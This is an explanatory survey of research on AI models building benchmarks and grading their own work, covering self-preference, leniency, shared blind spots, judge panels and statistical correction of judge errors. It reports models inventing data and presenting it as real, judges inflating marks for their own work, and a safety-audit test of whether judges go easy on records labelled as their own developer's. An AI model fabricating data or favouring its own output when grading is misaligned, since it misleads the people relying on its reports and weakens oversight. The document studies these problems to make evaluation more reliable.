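AIMultiple, a company that publishes technology comparisons, asked 16 models to design benchmarks. Kalelioğlu (2026) describes the results in *Agentic IT*. Each model built one benchmark for turning questions into database queries and another for choosing and calling software functions, for a total of 32. For each benchmark, the model wrote at least 24 test cases, a runner and a scorer, then tested four other models. In the prompt, AIMultiple told the models to decide which quality standards a benchmark needs and to show that their benchmarks met them.

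None of the 32 submissions included a test of its scorer on a blank answer or on an answer known to be right. When AIMultiple reran the scorers on the saved responses, all 32 reproduced their published results. The scorers were therefore consistent, but the models had not shown that the results were right.

Nobody had tested the scorers in these two ways, but they may still have been sound. Models may also still be able to run the checks. In a pilot, GPT-5.5 ran them for both topics under a version of the prompt that named them. One prompt is little evidence, but asking for the checks by name takes almost no effort.

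*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an academic project, gives agents a similar job but judges the outcome differently. An agent has 16 hours to write tasks and a scorer that reproduce the results of an expensive existing benchmark at lower cost. It sees how some models scored on the original but not how others did. EvalBuilder then collects new answers from all the models, so the agent can't improve its result by inventing or selecting responses. It measures whether the new benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the original and gives them similar scores.

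Both measurements are necessary. If a scorer gives every model ten extra points for blank answers, the order stays the same, and only comparing the scores would reveal the error. EvalBuilder still uses the agent's own scorer for the final result, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards are not a complete audit of the scorer's code. Checking for agreement also requires an existing benchmark.

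### Benchmarks that favour their author

If a model's misunderstandings enter its reference answers, it should do better on its own benchmark than it deserves. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model wrote benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took them. Because some benchmarks are harder than others, Yuan and colleagues used relative performance:

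relative performance = accuracy of the model / average accuracy of a group of reference models

A model's bias is its relative performance on the benchmark it wrote minus its relative performance on a human-made one. The bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are relative to the reference models' average score, not accuracy points. If that average is 60% on both benchmarks, a bias of 0.103 raises the model's score on its own benchmark by about 6 points.

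Three further experiments changed one part of the benchmark at a time.

| What the tested model supplied | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The effects overlap, so their sum is larger than the total. Reference answers account for 67% of the sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. Their effect reflects the shared misunderstanding, in which a model writes a wrong answer into the key and later gives the same wrong answer in the test.

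Another model, o3-mini, judged 87.7% of the generated mathematics answers to be correct. Suppose that 12 of 100 answers in a key are wrong and that the model that wrote the key repeats 8 of these errors when it takes the test. It gets 8 points on those 12 questions, while a competitor that answers all 12 correctly gets none. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so their bias may be smaller there, but people also ask them to write harder questions.

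Yuan and colleagues reduced the bias by having the models correct each other's answers, rewrite each other's questions and share ideas for topics. This helped only a little in mathematics, where the bias fell from 0.121 to 0.100 in a separate set of runs. Combining tasks from several models into one benchmark then reduced it to 0.022. No model had written the whole test, and the models that wrote it made different errors.

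The bias can also arise without a shared answer key. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested translation into English from four languages for which little text exists, including Bemba and Aymara. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated the texts, and each scored the translations of the texts it had written. Averaged over the four languages, each model's scores ranked its own translations first.

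Xu and colleagues compared the rank a model got on its own benchmark with its average rank on the other two benchmarks. They repeated this with an independent translation metric instead of the scores given by the model that wrote the benchmark, which isolates the effect of writing the texts. The table shows how many places higher, out of three, a model ranked on its own benchmark.

| Model | Wrote the texts | Wrote the texts and scored the translations |
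|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Most of GPT-4.1's advantage came from writing the texts, while Claude's came mainly from scoring. The effect of Claude's texts alone was not statistically significant. All these figures probably overstate a model's own bias somewhat, because the other two models also favoured themselves and so ranked it lower.

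The texts suggest that this advantage arose because the models were not fluent in these languages and each fell back on its own stock phrases. Heavy repetition appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's texts, and models translated their own repetitive texts better than their competitors did. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, no advantage exceeded 0.15 places. On general chat prompts in English and Korean, the advantage was also close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the other models ranked it.

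*DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, found no such bias. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each generated 684 candidate tasks. The paper used a regression to test whether models did better on tasks from their own developer's model, after allowing for the difficulty of each generator's tasks and several other factors. The effect was small and not statistically significant. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on all three sets, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91, where 1 means an identical order.

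This is compatible with the other two studies. Models are fluent in common programming languages but not in Bemba. DevBench used automatic validation and human review, which can remove wrong reference answers, the largest source of bias in Yuan and colleagues' data. It also tested for favouritism towards models from the same developer, which may be weaker than a model's advantage on tasks it wrote itself.

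In Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark, Claude models wrote the descriptions of the coding requests, but tests by the projects' human developers decided whether a solution passed. A model therefore couldn't pass by repeating its own mistake. Models from three families had to accept each description, and the developers' own code had to pass every test. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the writers, finished last of the ten models tested. Two newer Claude models finished first and second, so the results don't rule out some advantage from the wording.

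## The model as judge of its own work

A script can check what can_return does on day 30, but not whether a paper explains its data clearly or whether an agent misled its user. Evaluators often leave such questions to a judge, and in a self-run evaluation the judge may be the model that did the work.

A judge needs a *rubric* (a scoring guide), the output, and instructions on the form of its verdict. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, used a typical arrangement. Models wrote small research projects, each with a paper about the findings and scripts that downloaded and analysed a dataset. The judge received the assignment, a rubric of 26 items worth 108 points, all the files as text, and a record of which scripts had run. For each item, it had to cite evidence, award a whole number of points, and explain any deduction.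 A program then added up the points. A few faults, such as using invented data in the paper, reduced the whole score to zero. The prompt warned the judge that text in the project that claimed a score or addressed a grader carried no authority.

Other judges give no points and only choose the better of two outputs.

### Why a model's mark for itself may be too high

A high mark that a model gives itself can have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy:

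- *Leniency* is a tendency to give high marks to everyone's work.
- *Self-preference* is a tendency to score one's own output higher than equally good output from others.
- A *shared blind spot* is a kind of error that the model makes when it writes and overlooks when it judges, no matter who made it.

Separating leniency from the other two requires several judges to mark the same work. Suppose models A and B each write a project, and each marks both projects.

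| Judge | A's project | B's project |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 75 |

A scores its own project 15 points higher than B does (85 against 70) and B's project 5 points higher than B does (80 against 75), so on average A marks 10 points higher. The same arithmetic as for the own-harness advantage gives an own-work advantage of (85 + 75 − 80 − 70)/2 = 5 points. A's 15-point gap is therefore 10 points of leniency plus 5 points of own-work advantage. B has the same own-work advantage, but because it marks 10 points lower on average, it still scores its own project 5 points lower than A does.

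The 5 points can come from self-preference or from blind spots. If an evaluator keeps the work the same and changes only the author's name, any change in the mark is due to the name. To test for a blind spot, the evaluator needs someone else's work with known errors, some of a kind the judge makes itself and some of other kinds. An error that both A and B overlook won't show up in the grid.

### Seven models marking the same projects

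Alexander used seven models from five developers. Each model wrote 21 projects and revised each one twice, usually with a judge's comments. Every model then marked the first and final versions of all the projects, including its own. The table compares the marks for the final versions, in per cent. Alexander reports the first and last columns, and the middle column is their sum.

| Writer | Average mark from the other six models | Mark from the writer itself | Difference |
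|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94 | 87 | −7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 93 | 90 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86 | 85 | −1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 86 | 94 | +8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71 | 94 | +23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | 82 | +37 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36 | 40 | +4 |

On average, a model marked its own project about 9 points higher than the other models did. If each model had graded only itself, DeepSeek and Gemini would have tied for first and Opus would have come fourth.

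Much of this is general leniency or strictness. Alexander notes that models that marked their own work generously or harshly tended to mark everyone else's the same way. Across the shared projects, Gemini's marks averaged 78% and Opus's 55%. If each judge raised or lowered every model's marks by a fixed number of points, this alone would put their differences in the last column 27 points apart (23 × 7/6, since each model is compared with the other six). They are 30 points apart, so leniency can account for nearly all of the contrast between Gemini and Opus.

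Leniency may explain some of the average of 9 points, but only because it varied from project to project. If a judge gives everyone ten extra points, its own entry in the last column rises by ten and the other six fall by ten in total, so the average doesn't change. In practice, the strictest and the most generous judge differed by 10 points on GLM's first versions and by 54 on Haiku's. Weaker projects can gain more from a lenient judge. A judge that gives back half of all missing points adds 3 points to a project worth 94 and 27.5 to one worth 45. Haiku and Gemini were the most generous judges and also wrote some of the weaker projects, so their leniency could have raised their own scores considerably.

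To see how much marks vary by chance, Alexander had the judge in each run mark the final version three times. The three marks differed by almost 4 points on average, from about 2 for GPT-6 Sol to 5 for GLM. This variation has little effect on an average over 21 projects but a large effect on a single project's score. About half of the changes in score from one round of revision to the next were no larger than this variation.

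Gemini gave a third of the projects three identical marks, a higher share than any other judge, mainly because so many of its marks were 100%.

The judges agreed much more about which work was better than about what mark it deserved. Haiku's marking was erratic, but the correlation between any two of the other judges' marks was between 0.78 and 0.99. When comparing several models, using one judge for all of them is therefore safer than having each model mark its own work.

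"Lenient" here means more lenient than other models. When the seven judges marked 56 student projects without a record of which scripts had run, all of them marked lower than the human teaching assistants. On average, Haiku was 6 points lower, Opus 41 and GPT-6 Sol 48. But Opus's marks correlated best with the teaching assistants' (0.74) and Haiku's correlated worst (0.46), so the judge whose average is closest to a human's can still be the worst at telling good work from bad. Statistical correction can remove a steady offset like Opus's, but it can't fix marks that rank the projects in the wrong order.

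A developer who has each new version of a model grade itself also changes the judge each time. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested the effect of changing the judge while keeping the outputs the same. They had four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 judge four sets of outputs that people had already judged. Accuracy clearly improved only from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size, and only on two of the four sets. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before. So a developer can't attribute a rise in self-given scores to better work, or safely assume that the newer judge is more accurate.

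### Errors that the writer and the judge have in common

Haiku's 37-point difference needs an explanation beyond leniency, because Gemini was just as lenient on average and had a difference of only 23 points. As a writer, Haiku often made up its data and presented them as real, so 15 of its 21 first versions scored zero overall. GPT-6 Sol gave the 21 versions an average of 0%, Opus 2% and Haiku itself 54%. For the rubric item on data, Sol gave 2 points out of 10 and Haiku gave 9.

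Alexander then planted the same fault. He copied one finished project with a high score and changed the download script to generate random numbers and label them as US Geological Survey data. Each judge marked this copy three times. Six judges gave it zero every time, and Haiku gave it 100% every time.

Haiku also gave 100% to the untouched project and to six copies with other faults, so what looks like a shared blind spot may be a failure to notice most faults, including those it would never commit. The results would show a blind spot specific to its own mistakes only if Haiku had caught other errors of similar importance, and it caught none.

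Haiku did sometimes detect invented data. In the three runs where it judged its own work throughout, it gave all three first versions zero. The other models gave the final versions from those runs an average of 36%. Haiku's final versions scored 45% when Opus was the judge, and only 8% when Haiku revised its work without feedback. Haiku could evidently fix the problem once a judge, sometimes Haiku itself, had pointed it out. There were three runs for each pair of writer and judge, so the gap between 36% and 45% could be due to chance.

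A model may well judge answers poorly because it writes them poorly. Alexander cites a finding by Zhou and colleagues that a model's ability to check answers tends to follow its ability to produce them. If so, a model's judgment of its own work is least reliable on the tasks it does worst, where an accurate judgment would lower its score the most.

### Changing only the name of the author

The marks in Alexander's study can't show whether a judge favours its own developer's name, because the prompt described every project as a student's work. The projects did contain statements about the use of AI tools, but these often named the wrong developer. All 21 final papers by DeepSeek's model and 17 of the 21 by Gemini named Anthropic as the tool's developer.

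Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April, describes a test of exactly this. Anthropic often has Claude models review records of what other Claude models did, so it wanted to know whether they go easy on their own kind. The test worked as follows:

1. A small model produced records of agents at work. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user.
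2. The tested model scored how safe the agent's behaviour was, on a ten-point scale.
3. The prompt told the tested model either that Claude had produced the record or that another company's model had.
4. The bias was the average difference between the scores for the same records under the two descriptions.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured supposed Claude records by less than 0.2 points. An earlier version of Mythos Preview showed a bias of less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured these records, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude, and Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured them in three of the four versions of the test.

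Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, reports a later measurement. Mythos 5.1 scored records presented as Claude's 0.1 points higher, the first clear bias in a new Claude model since Opus 4.7. This doesn't necessarily mean it is more biased than Mythos Preview, whose bias was just under 0.1, because a more precise measurement can make the same small bias statistically significant.

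An average increase of 0.1 points on a ten-point scale is tiny, but the average doesn't show whether the judge raised many records slightly or raised one in fifty by five points and left the rest alone. The second pattern would hardly matter in a general comparison of models, but it could matter a great deal when the judge is supposed to catch a rare serious violation, as in a safety audit.

The design isolates the effect of the name well. The same judge scores the same record both times, so its leniency and blind spots cancel out. For the same reason, a result of zero is not evidence that the judge is strict enough or notices what it should. For example, a judge that gave every record ten out of ten would also get a result of zero.

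The test also can't detect whether a judge favours its own work when nobody tells it whose work it is reading. Anthropic took the records from a model that was not among the judges, so that no judge could recognise its own work. In real use, a judge does read its own work, and it may recognise the style or find familiar phrasing and reasoning more convincing. *Section 7*, a summary of the part of the Mythos Preview card on impressions of the model, describes a relevant experiment in which models wrote imitations of users' messages and then had to tell conversations containing their imitations from real ones. Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance and Opus 4.6 scored 0.19 above, while Haiku 4.5 did no better than guessing.

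The models that react least to a stated name seem to be the best at spotting their own text. Telling a model's text from a person's is easier than telling it from another model's, and a model that recognises its own work does not necessarily favour it. Still, low bias in the name test is only weak evidence of how these models treat work that really is theirs. A fuller test would give the judge its own work and others' work, unlabelled and matched for quality by a trusted grader, and compare the marks after allowing for leniency.

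### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

A majority vote among several judges can correct one judge's error only if most of the others judge that output correctly. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, three judges reach the right verdict in 89.6% of cases and five in 94.2%. But judges tend to be wrong about the same outputs, so the actual gain is usually smaller.

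Yang and colleagues used a beta-binomial model to calculate how much this matters. Let p be the accuracy of a single judge and ρ the correlation between the errors of two judges. The model gives each item its own probability q that a judge gets it right. Easy items have a q near 1, and items that mislead the judges have a q near 0. Across items, q follows a beta distribution with parameters

α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

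The average of q is always p. If ρ is close to 0, s is very large and q is close to p for every item, so the votes are practically independent. If ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0 and q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the judges are all correct or all wrong together.

For a given item, the probability that at least two of three judges are right is 3q²(1 − q) + q³, or 3q² − 2q³. The panel's accuracy is the average of this over all items. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, the average of q² is 0.752 and the average of q³ is about 0.725, which gives

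3 × 0.752 − 2 × 0.725 ≈ 0.805

The table gives the accuracy for other cases, always with p = 0.8.

| Correlation of errors | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.2 | 80.0% | 85.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.7 | 80.0% | 80.5% | 80.7% |

At a correlation of 0.7, four extra judges add less than one point. At 0.2, two extra judges add more than five.

Yang and colleagues formed panels by asking one model for its verdict several times, with settings that made its answers vary. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers chosen to mislead judges, the correlation between votes (ρ) was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. The formula for independent votes was off from the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM, a broader set, while the beta-binomial model was off by 0.8 and 0.4 points.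 The good fit is partly expected because they estimated ρ from the same panels' votes, but it does show that correlation is enough to explain why the extra votes helped so little.

The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the LLMBar pairs with one vote, 47.5% with a majority of three votes and 48.2% with five. If the votes had been independent, accuracy would have fallen to about 43% with five, because the model was right less than half the time. On items that mislead most judges, adding judges with independent errors makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

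### Panels from one family and mixed panels

Yang and colleagues tried combining different models, a natural next step if one model's votes are nearly copies of each other. They found that these mixed panels also did worse than independent errors would predict, and concluded that mixing model families does not by itself make errors independent when all judges work from the same prompt.

Part of the reason may be that judges from different families have similar habits. All eight of Yang and colleagues' judges sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. The smallest Qwen3 model did so for 32% of the pairs and the MiniMax models for 12 to 15%. If every judge on a panel sees the answers in the same order, a shared preference for one position biases all their votes toward the same answer. Showing half of the judges the reverse order would remove that cause at no extra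 cost. Ambiguous rubrics and subtle errors would still mislead judges from every family.

Yang and colleagues did not test panels of different models from one family, but Alexander's planted faults allow a small comparison. The table gives the average marks for the untouched project and for copies with one fault each. The middle column shows marks from a panel of the two Anthropic models, and the last column shows marks from a panel of all seven models.

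| Version of the project | Haiku 4.5 alone | Opus 5.5 and Haiku 4.5 | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 100 | 91 | 95 |
| Invented data | 100 | 50 | 14 |
| Model lacks an adjustment that the paper describes | 100 | 88.5 | 90 |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 100 | 91 | 92 |
| Tests that check nothing | 100 | 90 | 92 |
| Wrong source named for the data | 100 | 91.5 | 93 |

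Asking Haiku repeatedly would never have exposed the invented data. Adding a stronger model from the same developer did expose them, so models from the same family don't necessarily miss the same problems. The mixed panel did better still, because Haiku was only one of its seven members and the other six all gave the project zero.

The mixed panel was little help with the wrong headline result. The average mark fell by 3 points, less than the typical difference between repeated marks by the same judge, and Opus, Haiku and Gemini deducted nothing. Either most of the judges missed the error or the rubric gave it too little weight. Either way, a reader would see seven models from five developers agree that a paper with a false headline result deserves about 92%. These figures come from a single project, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

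Alexander recommends that automated reviews use at least two frontier models and run at least twice, which would reduce noise and expose faults that only some models miss. To catch a fault that all of them miss, an evaluator needs a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as a script that recalculates the headline figure from the data.

Averaging also discards the disagreements between judges, which are a mixed panel's most useful output. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade how even-handedly models treat opposing political requests, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a second grading of 250 prompts by GPT-5. The two judges differed most about Llama 4. When people read those answers, they found that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed although one answer sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked. An average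 of the two scores would have hidden this difference in how the judges applied the rubric.

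## Correcting a score for the grader's errors

An evaluator can get an accurate score from a grader that makes mistakes if they know how often it makes each kind of mistake. Epidemiologists have long used a screening test's rates of missed cases and false alarms to estimate, from the share of positive results, how many people are ill. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to model judges. The correction works for any grader that returns a pass or a fail.

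### From the observed pass rate to the true accuracy

Let t be the true accuracy, the share of outputs that are right. Let q1 be the rate at which right outputs pass and q0 the rate at which wrong outputs fail. Wrong outputs then pass at the rate 1 − q0, and the observed pass rate is

p = t·q1 + (1 − t)(1 − q0)

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose 60 of 100 outputs are right, and the judge passes 95% of right outputs and fails 70% of wrong ones. It passes 57 of the 60 right outputs and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so the observed score is 69%. The correction gives (0.69 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.39/0.65 = 0.60.

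A raw score can also be too low. With these error rates, false passes outnumber false fails only when the true accuracy is below 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. A model that is right 95% of the time would score 91.8%, because it produces too few wrong outputs for the false passes to offset the false fails.

### Error rates measured on other models' outputs

The correction needs the error rates that the judge has on the tested model's outputs. In self-grading these may differ from its error rates on everyone else's, because of self-preference and shared blind spots. Suppose the evaluator measured q0 on other models' outputs and got 0.90, while the judge fails only 70% of its own wrong outputs. The "corrected" score is then

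(0.69 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.59/0.85 = 0.694

This is more than nine points too high and slightly worse than no correction at all.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula for this error. Let Δq1 and Δq0 be the judge's rates on the tested model's outputs minus the borrowed rates, and let J be the borrowed q0 + q1 − 1. With plenty of data, the corrected score is off by

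[t·Δq1 − (1 − t)·Δq0] / J

In the example this is (0.4 × 0.20)/0.85 = 0.094. Because the weights are t and 1 − t, a mistake about q1 matters more as the model's true accuracy rises, and a mistake about q0 matters less. If the true accuracy were 90%, the same error in q0 would add only 2.4 points.

### Drawing and labelling a calibration set

To measure the right error rates, an evaluator needs a calibration set of the tested model's own outputs. A sound procedure has four steps:

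1. Draw outputs at random from the tested model's attempts at the evaluation's tasks.
2. Have people, or another trusted source, label each output right or wrong without seeing the judge's verdict.
3. Run the judge on the same outputs, with the same prompt and settings as in the evaluation.
4. Take q1 as the share of right outputs that passed, and q0 as the share of wrong outputs that failed.

The calibration set doesn't need the same mix of right and wrong outputs as the evaluation, because each error rate is estimated from only the right outputs or only the wrong ones. Lee and colleagues use this to save labels. They first collect about ten outputs of each kind, roughly estimate the two error rates, and calculate how to divide the remaining labels between right and wrong outputs.

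The judge's error rates do have to be the same in the evaluation as on the calibration set. They may differ if the outputs become longer or change in style. Revising a harness against the judge's score is a particular risk, because this process tends to keep versions whose wrong outputs the judge passes. A q0 measured before the revisions would then be too high, so the calibration outputs should come from the final version.

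The labels also need to come from a source that doesn't share the judge's errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, used 54 folders of code as its reference set. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, most of its agreement figures therefore measure agreement with a model. All the agents and judges came from one model family.

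Suppose the same judge grades 250 outputs, of which 150 are right and 100 wrong, and passes 30 of the wrong ones. A related model supplies the labels and mistakes 20 of those 30 for right answers, but makes no other errors. The calibration set now seems to contain 170 right outputs and 80 wrong ones, so the estimated q0 rises from 0.70 to 0.875. The correction then returns 68%, the same score the labelling model would have given.

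### How the size of the calibration set enters the interval

A corrected score is uncertain because the evaluation has a limited number of outputs and because the error rates are estimates. If the judge grades n outputs and the calibration set has m1 right and m0 wrong outputs, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + t²·q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

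The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the estimate. The figures below leave out Lee and colleagues' minor adjustments for small samples.

In the running example, the judge grades 1,000 outputs and people label 200 others, of which 120 are right and 80 are wrong. The table compares four ways of using these data.

| Method | Centre of the interval | 95% margin |
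|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 69% | ±2.9 points |
| Correction formula | 60% | ±8.4 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% | ±6.8 points |
| Human labels and judge combined | 60% | ±5.3 points |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar evaluations and found that intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values of t. Intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

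The human labels alone do better than the correction formula, which uses them only to estimate error rates and ignores that 120 of the 200 outputs were right. The last row shows a method called prediction-powered inference, which uses this information too. It starts from the share of labelled outputs that people found right, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled outputs and its pass rate on the labelled ones. In this example the best fraction is about 0.61. If people found 58% of their sample right, and the judge passed 67% of that sample and 69% of the rest, the estimate would be 58 + 0.61 × 2, or about 59.2%. But this method requires the labelled outputs to have the same mix of right and wrong as the others.

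Even unlimited judging would only reduce the correction formula's margin to about 7.2 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 410 human labels. A judge with equal error rates on right and wrong outputs has to be correct at least 85.4% of the time before the formula can beat human labels alone. With a judge that is correct 90% of the time, the formula beats them only if the evaluated model's true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the formula to win, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

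The formula becomes unstable when q0 + q1 is close to 1, because its denominator, J, is then close to zero. J is the difference between the pass rates of right and wrong outputs. If J is 0.10, an error of one point in the observed pass rate moves the corrected score by ten points. If J is zero, the judge passes right and wrong outputs equally often, for example by passing everything, and its verdicts contain no information about accuracy.

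### What bounds on the error rates can give

Sometimes an evaluator can't measure the error rates precisely but can put limits on them. Suppose q0 is between 0.60 and 0.80 and q1 is between 0.90 and 1.00. An observed pass rate of 69% then means the true accuracy is between 48% and 70%. This range is wide, but it rules out many claims, including that the model is right three quarters of the time.

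Bounds on the judge's error rates can also make an estimate based on few labels more accurate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the tested model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They allow the error rates to vary only within bounds calculated from the labelled outputs, which are wider when there are fewer labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods. Estimating separate error rates for outputs on which the judge was more and less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. The typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, fell by only up to about 5% and 16% respectively. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

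If the bounds are too narrow to include the true rates, the result is biased, and grading more outputs does not remove the bias. Bounds taken from other models' outputs are therefore as risky in self-grading as a borrowed error rate. With q1 at 0.95 and q0 bounded between 0.85 and 0.95, the running example gives an accuracy between 67.5% and 71.1%, which excludes the true 60%.

### Why comparisons are more fragile than single scores

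Developers often want to know whether one model is better than another, but the judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose model A judges its own outputs and model B's. It passes 95% of correct outputs from either model, but it fails 90% of B's wrong outputs and only 70% of its own.

| Score | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60.0 | 64.0 | −4.0 |
| A's raw verdicts | 69.0 | 64.4 | +4.6 |
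| Both corrected with error rates from B's outputs | 69.4 | 64.0 | +5.4 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60.0 | 64.0 | −4.0 |

A seems to lead although it is worse. Sharing one set of error rates makes the false lead larger, because the correction divides the whole observed difference by J, including the part caused by the judge's errors.

Fiedler found a larger failure of this kind on real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge, Mistral Large, saw their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether that reasoning led to the correct answer. The table gives the results for biology.

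| Estimate | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human-style labels and judge combined, separately for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The labels here came from the benchmark's answer key. The judge passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and J was 0.09 for Gemma. This judge was told to reject weak reasoning, and Gemma may have reached some of its right answers that way. Only the combined method got the direction of the difference right, and even its interval excludes the true difference.

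A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, belongs to the same family as Gemma 3, yet it also passed only 74.6% of Gemma 3's right answers, compared with 97.5% of Qwen's. So an evaluator can't assume that a judge will score a model from its own family too high, and adjust the score downward.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. Using the same error rates for both models is risky when that difference is large, and can still mislead when it is small. In mathematics, with Mistral Large as the grader, the difference in J was not statistically significant and the two models were almost equally accurate. Correcting their scores with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

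Even a judge that agrees closely with people can rank models in the wrong order. If it matches the true labels on 95% of each model's outputs, it can overrate one model by 5 points and underrate another by 5, which is enough to reverse a true difference of less than 10 points. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) also describes a case where the ranking is completely reversed. An older model supplies the answer key for a set of yes/no questions, and every newer model correctly answers all the questions the older one did, plus some more. Each additional right answer contradicts the key and counts as an error, so the best model gets the lowest score.

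### Biases that the judge's own verdicts cannot reveal

Trusted labels are expensive to collect, but a judge's verdicts alone are generally not enough to estimate its bias. An observed pass rate of 69% is as consistent with a perfect judge and a true accuracy of 69% as it is with the running example.

Pairwise comparisons seem to offer more information, since the judge compares many outputs with one another. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this does not help with biases that depend on a fixed feature of an output. They use a standard model of such comparisons, in which the probability that the judge prefers output a, shown first, to output b is

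σ(θa − θb + c(xa − xb) + κ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here θ is an output's quality and κ is the judge's preference for whichever output comes first. If the feature x is 1 for outputs the judge wrote and 0 for all others, then c is the strength of the judge's self-preference.

Suppose that κ is zero and the judge prefers its own outputs to another model's 73% of the time. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, this could mean that its outputs are one unit better and it has no self-preference, or that the outputs are equally good and it has a self-preference of one unit. Adding any amount to the quality of all the judge's outputs and subtracting the same amount from c leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with real judges, using elaborate wording as the feature instead of authorship. Even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about c. An evaluator can,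 however, measure position bias, κ, directly by showing the judge the same two outputs in both orders.

Statistical software will still estimate c if it includes an assumption about quality, usually that quality is unrelated to the feature. When the feature is authorship, this means assuming that the tested model's outputs are on average as good as everyone else's, which is the question the evaluation is meant to answer.

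One solution is to vary the feature while keeping the content the same. Xu and colleagues presented the same statements in terse and elaborate versions, which made c measurable. Changing only the stated author makes bias towards a name measurable too. Bias towards a model's style is harder to isolate because a rewrite by another model may also change the quality.

The other way is to use some trusted labels. Xu and colleagues applied a correction only if it matched a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the raw verdicts did. With ten or more such comparisons, this rule never accepted a correction that it should have rejected, although the true failure rate could be as high as 6%. But with 40 trusted comparisons, it accepted only 59% of the appropriate corrections.

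### How many trusted labels a judge can save

If some trusted labels are always necessary, a good judge might at least reduce the number. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on this saving. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Each output is either right or wrong, and the judge gives each a pass or a fail.
- The evaluator has trusted labels for a random sample of outputs, and any number of additional judge verdicts.
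- The method of estimation is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average whatever the judge's error rates are. It does not model which tasks are hard.
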